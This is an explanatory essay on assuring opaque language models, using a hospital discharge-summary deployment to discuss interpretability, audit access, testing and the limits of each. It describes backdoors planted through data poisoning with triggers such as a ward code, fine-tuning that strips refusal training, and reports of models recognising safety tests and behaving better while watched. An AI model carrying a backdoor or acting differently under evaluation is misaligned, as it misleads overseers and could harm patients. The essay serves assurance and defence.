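# Assuring language models whose internal workings are not understood

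## What makes a language model a black box

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants, coding tools and programs that summarise documents all run on such models. Developers train a model with an automatic procedure that starts from billions of random numbers and adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Developers do not write the rules the model uses to make predictions, and nobody can read the resulting numbers as rules. Opacity means that an observer can see the model's input and output but cannot explain, in terms a person can follow, why this input gave that output.

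Opacity is a practical problem for anyone who has to vouch for a model. A hospital might want to download a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's own doctor what happened on the ward. With ordinary software, the hospital could pay someone to read the code. But a language model's code is short and only sets out how to multiply the model's numbers together. Whatever the model has learned about discharge summaries is in those numbers.

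### From text to the next token

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about eight billion learned numbers that Meta published in 2024, has a list of roughly 128,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare drug name may take several.

The model first replaces each token with a list of 4,096 numbers from a learned table. These lists then pass through 32 layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, adds a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens to each token's list, so that the list for "she" can include information about which patient the note describes. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each list separately. It multiplies the list by grids of learned numbers to get 14,336 intermediate values, one for each "neuron", applies a simple nonlinear function to those values,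 and multiplies the results by another grid to produce a list of 4,096 numbers again.

The weights are the numbers learned during training, which then stay the same for every input. The layers compute intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ with every input.

After the last layer, one more grid of weights turns the final token's list into a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities:

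pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the text so far is "The patient went home on" and only three tokens are possible, with scores of 3 for "Monday", 1 for "aspirin" and 0 for "the". The formula gives them probabilities of 84, 11 and 4 percent. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. A 300-word summary takes around 400 runs.

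### Why the weights do not read like code

To find the month six months after August, a programmer would number the months and write `(8 + 6) % 12`, where the percent sign gives the remainder after division. The answer is 2, or February. A reader can learn a lot from that line without running it. The 12 is there because a year has twelve months, and the line treats every starting month the same way. It also has a bug, which a reviewer can catch before anyone tries June. Six months after June comes out as month 0, which does not exist.

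Llama's weights contain no line of code for finding the month six months after August. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, worked out part of how the model finds it. The model converts August to 8 and adds 6 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP, and the model uses the same 28 for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Each neuron is three lists of 4,096 weights, so the 28 together are about 344,000 decimal numbers, none of them labelled with a month.

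Feucht and colleagues found this by experimenting on the running model. In one experiment, they took a small part of the activations from the August question and pasted it into a run on an unrelated sum. In over 60 percent of such trials across the months, the model then output either the sum they had predicted, which for August is 14, or that sum plus 100. They could only partly explain the extra 100. Activations for the months lie around a circle, but the researchers could not find that circle at the place where the adding happens, so the natural guess that the model steps round it was wrong.

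Knowing the mechanism did not make the model reliable. It answered 82 percent of the month questions correctly for steps of up to a year, and most of its errors came when the count ran past December. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company behind much of the work, calls the explanation compelling but incomplete. To change the month in the answer, the researchers had to push the activations to many times their natural size.

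Size explains only some of the difficulty. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer model, with roughly 226,000 weights by its stated dimensions, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In code that is `(a + b) % 113`. The trained network does it with trigonometry. It places each number on several dials that turn at different speeds, combines the turns, and scores each candidate answer c by

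Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The five cosines all equal 1 when c is the right answer and largely cancel when it is wrong. For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7, which scores 5 if the five terms count equally, while its neighbour 8 scores about −2. Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing frequencies. Performance fell to chance without these five and improved slightly without all the others. The explanation is about as complete as any produced for a trained network, but it took a research project to find, even though a programmer can write the same function in one line.

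Some networks of this general type can be understood. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI research agent, includes one with just five adjustable numbers that adds two ten-digit numbers and got all 10,010 test sums right. The agent designed it deliberately, and its parts have stated jobs, such as a gate for the carry. Training, by contrast, does not favour steps that a person would recognise, and it can spread the resulting steps over billions of weights.

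A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not describe what it computed. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example. When Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59, one path inside it approximates the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. It learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately. Anthropic's method for tracing the computation directly captured only a fraction of it, and took a few hours of human effort on prompts of tens of words, whereas a set of ward notes can run to thousands.

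### Three sources of opacity

People call a model a black box for different reasons, which have different remedies. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three. The first is that a company keeps the system secret. The second is that most people lack the training to read code or mathematics. The third is that the scale and form of the computation prevent even a trained reader with access to every file from understanding it.

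Publishing the weights removes much of the secrecy, but rarely all of it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even an auditor who can see the weights, the training procedure and the source code typically does not get the training data. A hospital that downloads a model usually has the same access or less. The doctors on the ward still lack technical training, but the hospital can hire people who have it. The model's scale and form remain obstacles for everyone. Meta published Llama-3.1-8B in 2024, and the account of how it does arithmetic with months came out in May 2026 and covers 28 of its more than 450,000 neurons.

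*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, which run too many steps too fast for any person or group to check.

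Under this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time, so it can end. The network that adds modulo 113 was opaque to everyone until Nanda and colleagues worked out how it does so. Opacity also depends on which elements count as relevant. If every multiplication counts, any long computation is essentially opaque to humans, including a weather forecast, and the label is of little use to a hospital. If the relevant elements are whatever makes the model include or omit a patient's allergies, whether anyone could come to know them is an open research question.

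Writers disagree about how opaque language models are. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, observes that neither users nor engineers can currently follow the steps to an output as the model produces it. Schliesser doubts that they could always trace those steps afterwards, but does not rule out better methods later. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further and calls such systems opaque in principle as well as in practice. The arithmetic results seem to support Schliesser's more careful wording, at least for narrow behaviours.

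There is also a dispute about the source of opacity. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts following Humphreys attribute it to the limits of the person studying the system, when some opacity in machine learning does not arise from those limits. Humphreys's later work moved partly towards locating opacity in the system itself. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses "representational opacity", a term he introduced in 2021 for deep networks in which nobody can tell how the model represents its subject. In an ordinary scientific model, somebody decided which number stands for temperature and which for pressure, whereas nobody assigned a meaning to any of Llama's weights.

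### Access, understanding and assurance

"Black box" also has a narrower meaning, which concerns what an outsider is allowed to do with a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and study its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the weights and activations and train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which means access to documents, training data and the developer's internal test results.

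So a downloaded model can be white-box in this sense and still opaque. The hospital could record every activation behind a sentence in a summary and be no closer to explaining why the model wrote it. White-box access makes more methods available, including every experiment on Llama described above, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work.

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, for the most capable models, this confidence has to come from independent experts with access to non-public information, because outsiders have good reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own models. They propose four levels of assurance, with auditors seeing more and relying less on the company's word at each higher level. They judge that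 nobody can yet carry out the top two.

Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. It can supply evidence for assurance, but either can exist without the other. People have long relied on drugs that worked in trials, even when nobody knew their mechanism. A full account of how Llama adds months would not help assure a discharge summary. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes the best case for a link. Because the 28 neurons carry out a general method of addition, one can expect right answers on sums nobody has tried. A list of passed tests supports that expectation less directly. But the expectation holds only insofar as the same neurons keep performing the addition and controlling the output. The 82 percent on months suggests how much can go wrong after a correct sum.

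### Backdoors and the rising stakes

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. For example, a model might write sound discharge summaries but leave out the allergies of any patient whose notes contain a certain ward code.

Publishing the weights of a model with a backdoor doesn't reveal the backdoor, because nobody can read it in the weights. Testing may also never include the trigger that activates it. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, note that the backdoor stays dormant without its trigger, so the model has good accuracy on ordinary inputs, which lowers the user's suspicion.

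Most of the research that Cheng and colleagues survey concerns text classifiers, especially programs that label a film or product review as positive or negative. A backdoor in such a classifier makes it mislabel a review. Faults can do more harm in models that write whole documents, and more still in agents. An agent is a language model inside software that runs some of the model's output as commands, such as opening files, sending messages or changing records. The model itself differs very little, and still produces probabilities for the next token from weights that nobody can read. But a doctor can correct a faulty draft before signing it, whereas an agent with permission to edit the patient's record may have changed it before anyone looks.

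## Whether opacity makes a model unsafe to deploy

Many people think that nobody should rely on a language model for serious work while its workings remain opaque. Written out in steps, their argument runs:

1. Nobody can state the rule the model follows.
2. Tests cover only a minute share of the inputs the model could receive.
3. Without the rule, nobody can infer how the model will behave on untested inputs.
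4. On some of those inputs, a wrong output would do grave harm.
5. Therefore it is unsafe to deploy the model.

In the hospital's case, nobody can find in the weights the rule the model uses to include an allergy in a discharge summary. The hospital can test the model on a few thousand old sets of notes, but every new patient's notes will differ from all of them. If a summary omits a penicillin allergy, the patient's next prescription could be fatal.

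### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 is true of every large language model taken as a whole. The exceptions are narrow, like the 28 neurons that add months in Llama, though they may be getting wider. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative directions in which a neuron can respond) in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the reactions in *I Can See Everything* and concludes that the work is important but does not mean that anyone will soon solve interpretability. Knowing each neuron's function is also not enough to know the rule that determines how the model responds to a particular input.

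Premise 2 is true, since Llama's token list allows about 10⁵¹ different inputs of just ten tokens. But hardly any of those are notes that a ward would write. The share of possible inputs tested matters less than how well the tests represent the notes the hospital will give the model. A pollster who interviews a thousand voters also covers a tiny share of the electorate, but still learns a good deal about the rest if the sample is random.

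For the same reason, premise 3 is false as it stands. If the hospital tests the model on a random sample of last year's notes, and next year's notes are much the same, the sample's error rate is evidence about next year's error rate, whether or not anybody knows the rule. The sample is much weaker evidence about kinds of cases it missed, or about inputs somebody designed to set off a fault. If a certain ward code triggers a backdoor and appears nowhere in the sample, the test results won't reveal the backdoor. Someone who could read the rule would find the ward code in it, as a reviewer can find the June bug in the month-adding code without running it. This still leaves a narrower premise, that without the rule nobody can infer how the model will behave on inputs unlike the tested ones.

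Even then, knowing a rule helps only if the rule covers the unusual case. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp takes up perhaps a paragraph. They expect so short an explanation to leave out the edge cases, which is often where the risks are. A partial explanation could therefore falsely reassure the hospital about the inputs that worry it.

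Premise 4 depends almost entirely on what the model is used for, and the same model could be used to draft staff party invitations instead. The premise is also true of letters that doctors write themselves, since it requires only that harmful cases exist. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the model needs to know how often those cases occur and how bad they are.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "unsafe" can mean either that the model is likely to do harm or that nobody has shown that it isn't. The premises support at most the second meaning. That can be reason enough to refuse a deployment, just as regulators can refuse a drug because the company hasn't shown that it is safe, without having to show that it is dangerous. But opacity doesn't itself cause errors. An opaque model that gets one summary in 10,000 wrong will hurt fewer patients than a readable program that gets one in 100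 wrong.

### When testing cannot be enough

The argument is strongest where failure has to be extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from computers that control physical machinery, where engineers typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. A hospital that issues 20,000 discharge summaries a year would take 50,000 years to issue a billion. Engineers cannot measure a failure rate that low by testing alone, so they also build a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with each one, and they use testing to support that understanding.

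Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They judge it infeasible to understand a machine-learning component in this way, because developers arrive at its workings by experimenting on a limited set of examples. They still accept such components where failure matters, but recommend giving them little or no credit for safety and surrounding them with simpler parts that engineers understand and that can catch or block their errors. Engineers already do this with ordinary software of unknown origin, which they call "software of uncertain pedigree", and the hospital's downloaded model poses the same problem.

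People who take what they call the trustworthiness perspective do claim assurance for the AI component itself, based on careful training, fine-tuning, built-in guardrails and automated examination. They criticise these people for often failing to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence is needed. They see merit in both perspectives and expect most real systems to fall between the two, because some guards need machine learning themselves. A self-driving car's guard, for instance, has to recognise other vehicles.

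They accept that testing alone may be enough for "everyday risks". *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) also gives a reason to think that summarising is among the safer uses: a model working on a long text from the user has little opportunity to bring in unsuitable material from its training, although it may still misread the text. The same paper holds that language models have no model of the world and are therefore "completely unpredictable". This claim now looks too strong, since someone who knows how Llama adds months can predict some of its answers.

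### Replacing the model with one that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would address premise 1 by choosing another kind of model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) compares COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, with a list of three rules that has similar accuracy. COMPAS may draw on more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant can read those rules, notice if a clerk has entered the wrong age, and object.

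Rudin also objects to keeping the opaque model and attaching a simpler explanation to it. If the explanation matched the model on every input, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong on some inputs, and the user cannot tell which.

The evidence for this position comes mostly from data in named columns, such as age, blood pressure or number of arrests. Nobody has a short list of rules that turns forty pages of ward notes into a readable letter, so the hospital can follow Rudin's advice for only part of the task. For example, if the electronic record stores allergies as a list, ten lines of ordinary code can copy that list into the letter without using the language model.

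### The comparison with drugs

The best-known reply to the argument comes from medicine. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), observes that doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and lithium has helped people with bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still don't agree on how it works. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, it matters more to check that a treatment works than to explain why.

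Explanations can mislead, too. In the 1980s cardiologists gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The mechanism made sense, but when researchers later ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offer a theory to support this attitude in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They hold that a doctor may be justified in believing an algorithm's result if the process behind it reliably produces correct results. The evidence for reliability comes from checks on the software, tests of whether results hold when the set-up changes, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge of the field. They add two qualifications that people who cite them sometimes omit. Being justified in believing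 a result does not by itself justify acting on it, since a treatment decision also depends on what the patient values. And using a second program to explain the result leaves open why that program should be trusted.

The comparison with drugs also implies a need for testing, as Scherer (2017) recognises in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in the 1790s, before viruses were discovered and when the leading theory blamed such diseases on foul-smelling fumes. Today, Scherer argues, society accepts drugs with unknown mechanisms because regulators demand thorough trials first. Scherer expected courts to demand more testing of opaque AI as well. Whether trials would work as well for models as they do for drugs depends on whether several assumptions behind drug trials also hold for models.

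Drug trials rely partly on the product having stable effects. Next year's tablet contains the same compound as the tablet in the trial, and human bodies are alike enough for results in some patients to carry over to others. A downloaded language model can also stay the same, because its weights are a file that a hospital can keep using for years. A company that runs a model on its own servers, however, may change it overnight. It is more doubtful that a model's results on some patients' notes carry over to others. Patients share a biology that limits how differently they can respond to a drug, but nobody knows of anything similar that would make a language model treat two nearly identical sets of notes alike.

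Trials also depend on a known population. Researchers set out who may take part, and the licence then covers roughly those people. The hospital could do the same by restricting the model to adult patients on five wards with notes in English, and testing it again before adding a sixth. This works less well for a general chat assistant, because its developer can't predict what people will type.

Drug trials assume that nobody has designed the product to pass the trial, and this is the assumption that fails most clearly for language models. A dishonest drug company can hide bad results, but it cannot make a pill that is harmless to everyone in the trial and poisonous to later patients with a particular surname. Software can be designed to behave this way. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A person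 who poisons a language model's training data can plant a backdoor with much the same effect. Investigators could look for Volkswagen's fault in the car's code, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights.

Safety tests can also mislead when no one has sabotaged the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour dropped to zero in Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for harmful or dishonest conduct. This was mainly because the model had become much better at recognising tests, which a drug in a trial cannot do. When researchers adjusted the model's activations to weaken that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test.

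These findings come from tests of how very capable models behave when they have an opportunity to do wrong, and they don't obviously carry over to a small model summarising notes. The hospital can easily reduce the worry by testing on real notes in the real workflow, so that the tests closely resemble ordinary use. Such testing won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the notes. For a narrow task with a fixed file and a well-described set of patients, London's comparison therefore holds up fairly well for accidental faults, but not for planted ones.

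### The comparison with human minds

People also reply that patients trust doctors even though human minds are opaque. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention drivers, who often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the one next to it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a clearer case in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them gave position as a reason. A doctor's explanation of a decision may be no more accurate than Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the 1.

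The comparison with doctors is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nobody should rely on something they cannot explain. It is a weaker reason to rely on a language model, because trust in doctors rests on more than their past results. Doctors resemble the people who judge them, so a senior colleague knows from experience what a tired or hurried junior tends to get wrong and can look for it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the flaws of language models to be irregular, and if they are, experience of human error is a poor guide to them. Doctors also know that they can lose their licence.

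A model's errors are also more widely shared than a doctor's. A hospital's fifty doctors won't all overlook the same allergy in the same week, but every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same faults, including the copies used at other hospitals.

Hospitals check the work of their staff, whose minds are also opaque. A second nurse checks the dose of a dangerous drug, and a pharmacist reads the prescription. If comparing models to hospital staff shows anything about deployment, it is that models should face checks at least as strict.

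### The dispute among AI researchers

AI researchers mostly accept premise 1. They disagree about whether anyone can change it in time, and about how much safety depends on doing so.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for understanding models in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He traces many of the risks of AI to opacity. Because developers do not know how a model works inside, they cannot predict what harmful behaviour training may have produced, and they struggle to rule any out. Talking to the model is weak evidence of whether it deceives people, and Amodei compares it to asking somebody whether they are a terrorist. He proposes an "MRI for AI", a scan that would detect a wide range of faults. He bet strongly that interpretability research would produce such a scan within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was to detect most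 model problems reliably by 2027.

Amodei feared that extremely capable AI would arrive sooner, and the essay calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. This applies the argument from opacity to systems with great ability and a lot of freedom to act, where premise 4 is most plausible, so it has little bearing on discharge summaries.

Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition modulo 113 and heads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, answered in early May with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He used to think that safety has to come from looking inside a model, because a deceptive model can produce whatever words people want to hear, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. He now thinks this view holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. Interpretability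 tools produce errors of their own, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. It is also unclear whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90 percent, 99 percent or 99.99 percent of the model.

Nanda's claim is narrower than the post's title suggests, because it concerns only safeguards for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Without that level of reliability, Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods. Interpretability is one of them because its mistakes are likely to differ from those of behavioural tests. Talking to 80,000 Hours later in 2025, Nanda no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and didn't expect any other method to either.

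Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott argue against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model from its individual neurons and circuits upwards. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule, and they expect the neuron-by-neuron approach to fail for similar reasons. Their article lists a decade of methods that first excited researchers and then disappointed them. Hendrycks and Hiscott still support studying a model's internals, but they favour "representation engineering", which finds patterns of activity across many neurons at once and strengthens or suppresses them. They differ from Amodei largely in the level at which they would study a model and in thinking that safety does not have to wait for a full explanation.

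On that last point the field has moved towards the critics. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had turned away from complete reverse-engineering, which it described as still far out of reach, and towards problems where it could measure whether its methods helped. Hendrycks commented under the announcement that this outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". A year later Anthropic's team reported a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, and now gives priority to research likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months.

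Lindsey's reasons also support part of Amodei's case. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. If evidence from behaviour is getting weaker, evidence from a model's internal workings is more valuable, even when it is incomplete.

Amodei still has the same aim but now asks for more time to reach it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns that AI that helps build its successors could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The essay proposes slower development and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

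None of the three makes full understanding a condition for using today's models, and no large language model would meet such a condition.

### Which deployments demand understanding

Someone deciding about a particular deployment can get a long way with four questions.

1. Does anyone have a right to know the reasons for the output? Amodei gives the example of mortgage decisions, which the law in some places requires lenders to explain.
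2. How rare must a serious failure be, and can tests on realistic cases show that it is that rare?
3. Will the inputs stay like the tested ones? They may not if the work changes, or if somebody stands to gain from a failure and can influence the inputs or the training data.
4. Will a person or a separate program catch a bad output before it does harm that nobody can undo?

If someone has a right to the reasons for a model's output, reliability is not enough, and Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model applies. Otherwise, reliability is enough when tests can show that the model meets the required failure rate and the inputs in use will remain similar to those tested. If either condition fails, a good independent check can make up for it, because then only the model and the check together have to be reliable. Without such a check, deployment requires understanding whatever in the model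 could cause the serious failure. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, so the remaining options are to redesign the deployment or drop it.

Suppose the model leaves out an allergy in one in 500 of the hospital's 20,000 draft summaries a year, or 40 drafts. If the doctors who sign the summaries catch nine in ten of these, four go out wrong, and the hospital can compare that with the number its doctors get wrong when they write the summaries themselves. Now suppose the model also has a backdoor that removes the allergies of the 200 patients a year whose notes contain a certain ward code. The tests may have missed it completely, but doctors who check every draft against the record would still catch about 180 of the 200 omissions without knowing that the backdoor exists. If ordinary code copies the allergy list into the summary, neither fault can affect the list.

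These figures assume that doctors check the drafts, but after several hundred sound ones some will sign without reading. If the hospital sends the letters automatically, all 240 faulty ones go out. The case for deploying an agent that changes prescriptions in the record is weaker still. The model's weights could be identical in all three cases, but only the use in which doctors check the drafts can be justified by evidence of reliability that the hospital can collect.

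## Stating the claim, the threat and the access needed

Before the hospital collects evidence about the model, it has to decide what the evidence should show. The question "Is this model trustworthy?" is too broad to test, so the hospital needs a claim that specifies a failure, a limit on how often it may happen, the use it applies to and the confidence required. The claim also specifies whether the cause would be an accident or an adversary, meaning somebody who wants the model to fail.

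Suppose the hospital is choosing a language model for its group of ten hospitals, which together issue 200,000 discharge summaries a year. It wants to download a version of an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, such as Llama-3.1-8B, that an outside supplier has fine-tuned (trained further) on discharge letters. The pharmacists worry most about seriously wrong doses. They will accept at most one per 100,000 summaries, or two a year on average across the group.

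### Writing a claim that a test could refute

| Part of the claim | The hospital's choice | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A dose at least double, or at most half, what the doctor prescribed for the week | Two pharmacists read the same draft and disagree about whether it counts |
| Limit | One per 100,000 summaries | No number, or a number without "per what" |
| Use | Drafts for adults on named wards, from notes in English, with one fixed file of weights | The claim would read the same for any ward or any version of the model |
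| Confidence | 95 percent | An error rate without the number of summaries behind it |
| Cause | One claim for accidents and another for planted behaviour | "The model is safe and secure" |

The details of the claim matter. Some patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and a draft that says "daily" has the right number of milligrams but seven times the intended weekly dose. If a typical summary lists eight drugs, a limit of one error per 100,000 *doses* would allow 16 errors a year instead of two. The limit also applies to the model's drafts before doctors check them. If it applied to letters after doctors had caught nine errors in ten, the model could make ten times as many errors.

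Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm whose software summarises patients' care, has advertised the same limit, giving its "severe hallucination rate" as less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. The Texas attorney general called the firm's figures "likely inaccurate". Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and reached a settlement with no financial penalty, under which it must disclose how it defines and calculates such figures if it advertises them. Pieces said that the industry has no standard for classifying these errors. It uses an AI to check randomly chosen summaries against the medical record, and a physician reviews those the AI flags. A buyer would need to know how many severe errors the AI misses, because if it misses half of them, the true rate is double the rate that physicians confirm.

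The confidence level sets how much proof the hospital wants. At 95 percent, a model that breaks the limit should pass the test no more than 5 percent of the time. This puts the burden of proof on whoever says the model is good enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor keeps a starting presumption unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If r is the rate of seriously wrong doses, the auditor can presume either of these:

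- compliance: r ≤ 1/100,000
- non-compliance: r > 1/100,000

Suppose the supplier offers 500 test summaries, none with a seriously wrong dose. An auditor who presumes compliance has no reason to change their mind and passes the model, but one who presumes non-compliance is right to ask for more evidence. A model that gets a dose seriously wrong in one summary per 1,000, a hundred times the limit, would still have about a 61 percent chance of producing 500 summaries without such an error.

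The presumption also affects how much evidence companies provide. A New York City law requires bias audits of hiring software, with enough data to be "statistically significant", but does not specify what the auditor should presume. If auditors presume compliance, employers have an incentive to release as little data as they can, whereas a presumption of non-compliance means they have to release enough to change the auditors' minds.

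### Separate claims for accidents and sabotage

The hospital needs two claims about doses:

- The error claim: on next year's notes, if nobody interferes, the model writes a seriously wrong dose in at most one summary per 100,000.
- The backdoor claim: no trigger that an attacker could use makes the model write a seriously wrong dose in more than 1 percent of the summaries where the trigger is present.

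The error claim is about an average over the notes that the wards will write. The backdoor claim is about the worst case over a set of possible triggers, T:

max over t in T of Pr(seriously wrong dose when t is present) ≤ 1/100

The percentage in the backdoor claim is a limit on the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. This limit can be looser than the one in the error claim because most attackers want a trigger that works nearly every time.

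A model can satisfy the error claim and still fail the backdoor claim. For example, a backdoor might respond to one patient's name and multiply that patient's insulin dose by ten. If the patient leaves hospital once a year, the backdoor adds one error per 200,000 summaries, which is half the permitted rate. A low rate this year is also weak evidence of a low rate next year, because an attacker who gets the trigger into a standard template could affect every summary at once. The rate depends on what the attacker decides to do, so a sample of past notes cannot reveal it.

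The claims therefore need different evidence. For the error claim, the hospital needs a large, representative sample of notes and somebody to check the doses. For the backdoor claim, it needs a way to search for triggers that no sample is likely to contain, or evidence that nobody had the opportunity to plant a backdoor. The hospital cannot try every trigger, because Llama's token list allows about 16 billion triggers of two tokens and 2 × 10¹⁵ of three, and a trigger can also be a date or the length of the notes.

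The hospital also has to say whom it is worried about. An employee of the supplier could plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, and so could a stranger who slipped poisoned letters into the supplier's training data. The developer of the original model could have planted one earlier. A different person might trigger the backdoor, such as someone who can write a referral letter that ends up in the notes. If the trigger is a date, nobody has to act. The threat description is too vague unless it names an attacker, and it also has to limit what that attacker can do, because no evidence could support the claim if the attacker could do anything.

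### What each level of access allows

An assessor who can only query the model can estimate how often it gets doses wrong in normal use, and can try inputs that might make it fail.

Output probabilities make rare errors easier to see. Suppose a model about to write a dose gives "5" a probability of 99.99 percent and "50" a probability of 0.01 percent. An assessor who sees these probabilities can spot the risk in one run. With only the finished text, they would have to run the same notes about 10,000 times to expect one wrong dose. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for wider access, since evaluators can estimate performance directly instead of sampling. Companies have a reason to hesitate to share the probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's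 design.

Access to weights and activations lets an assessor calculate gradients, which show how a small change in any internal number would change the output. Attack programs can use gradients to search for an input that causes a failure, rather than guessing. This is harder with text than with images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Assessors can instead change the activations directly to see what failures the model is capable of, although they may not know which words would cause those failures.

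Access to the internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues consider a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An assessor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which the model didn't do this, but one with access to activations can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, this suggests that the model doesn't hold the information it would need to tailor its answers this way. The evidence depends on the quality of the probe, however, because a better one might succeed.

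Fine-tuning access lets an assessor train the model further to see what it could do. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, and a small number of new examples can undo almost all of that training. An assessor who undoes it learns which abilities the model still had. The result describes what the model could do after further training as well as what it does now, so it matters most when other people will be able to modify the model.

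Training data and records show how a model was made. An assessor can search the data for poisoned examples and use the developer's own test results to decide where to look next. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives an example from Facebook, whose formula for ranking posts around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about the weighting sooner. But the same data and training procedure can produce models that behave differently, so records cannot replace tests of the finished model.

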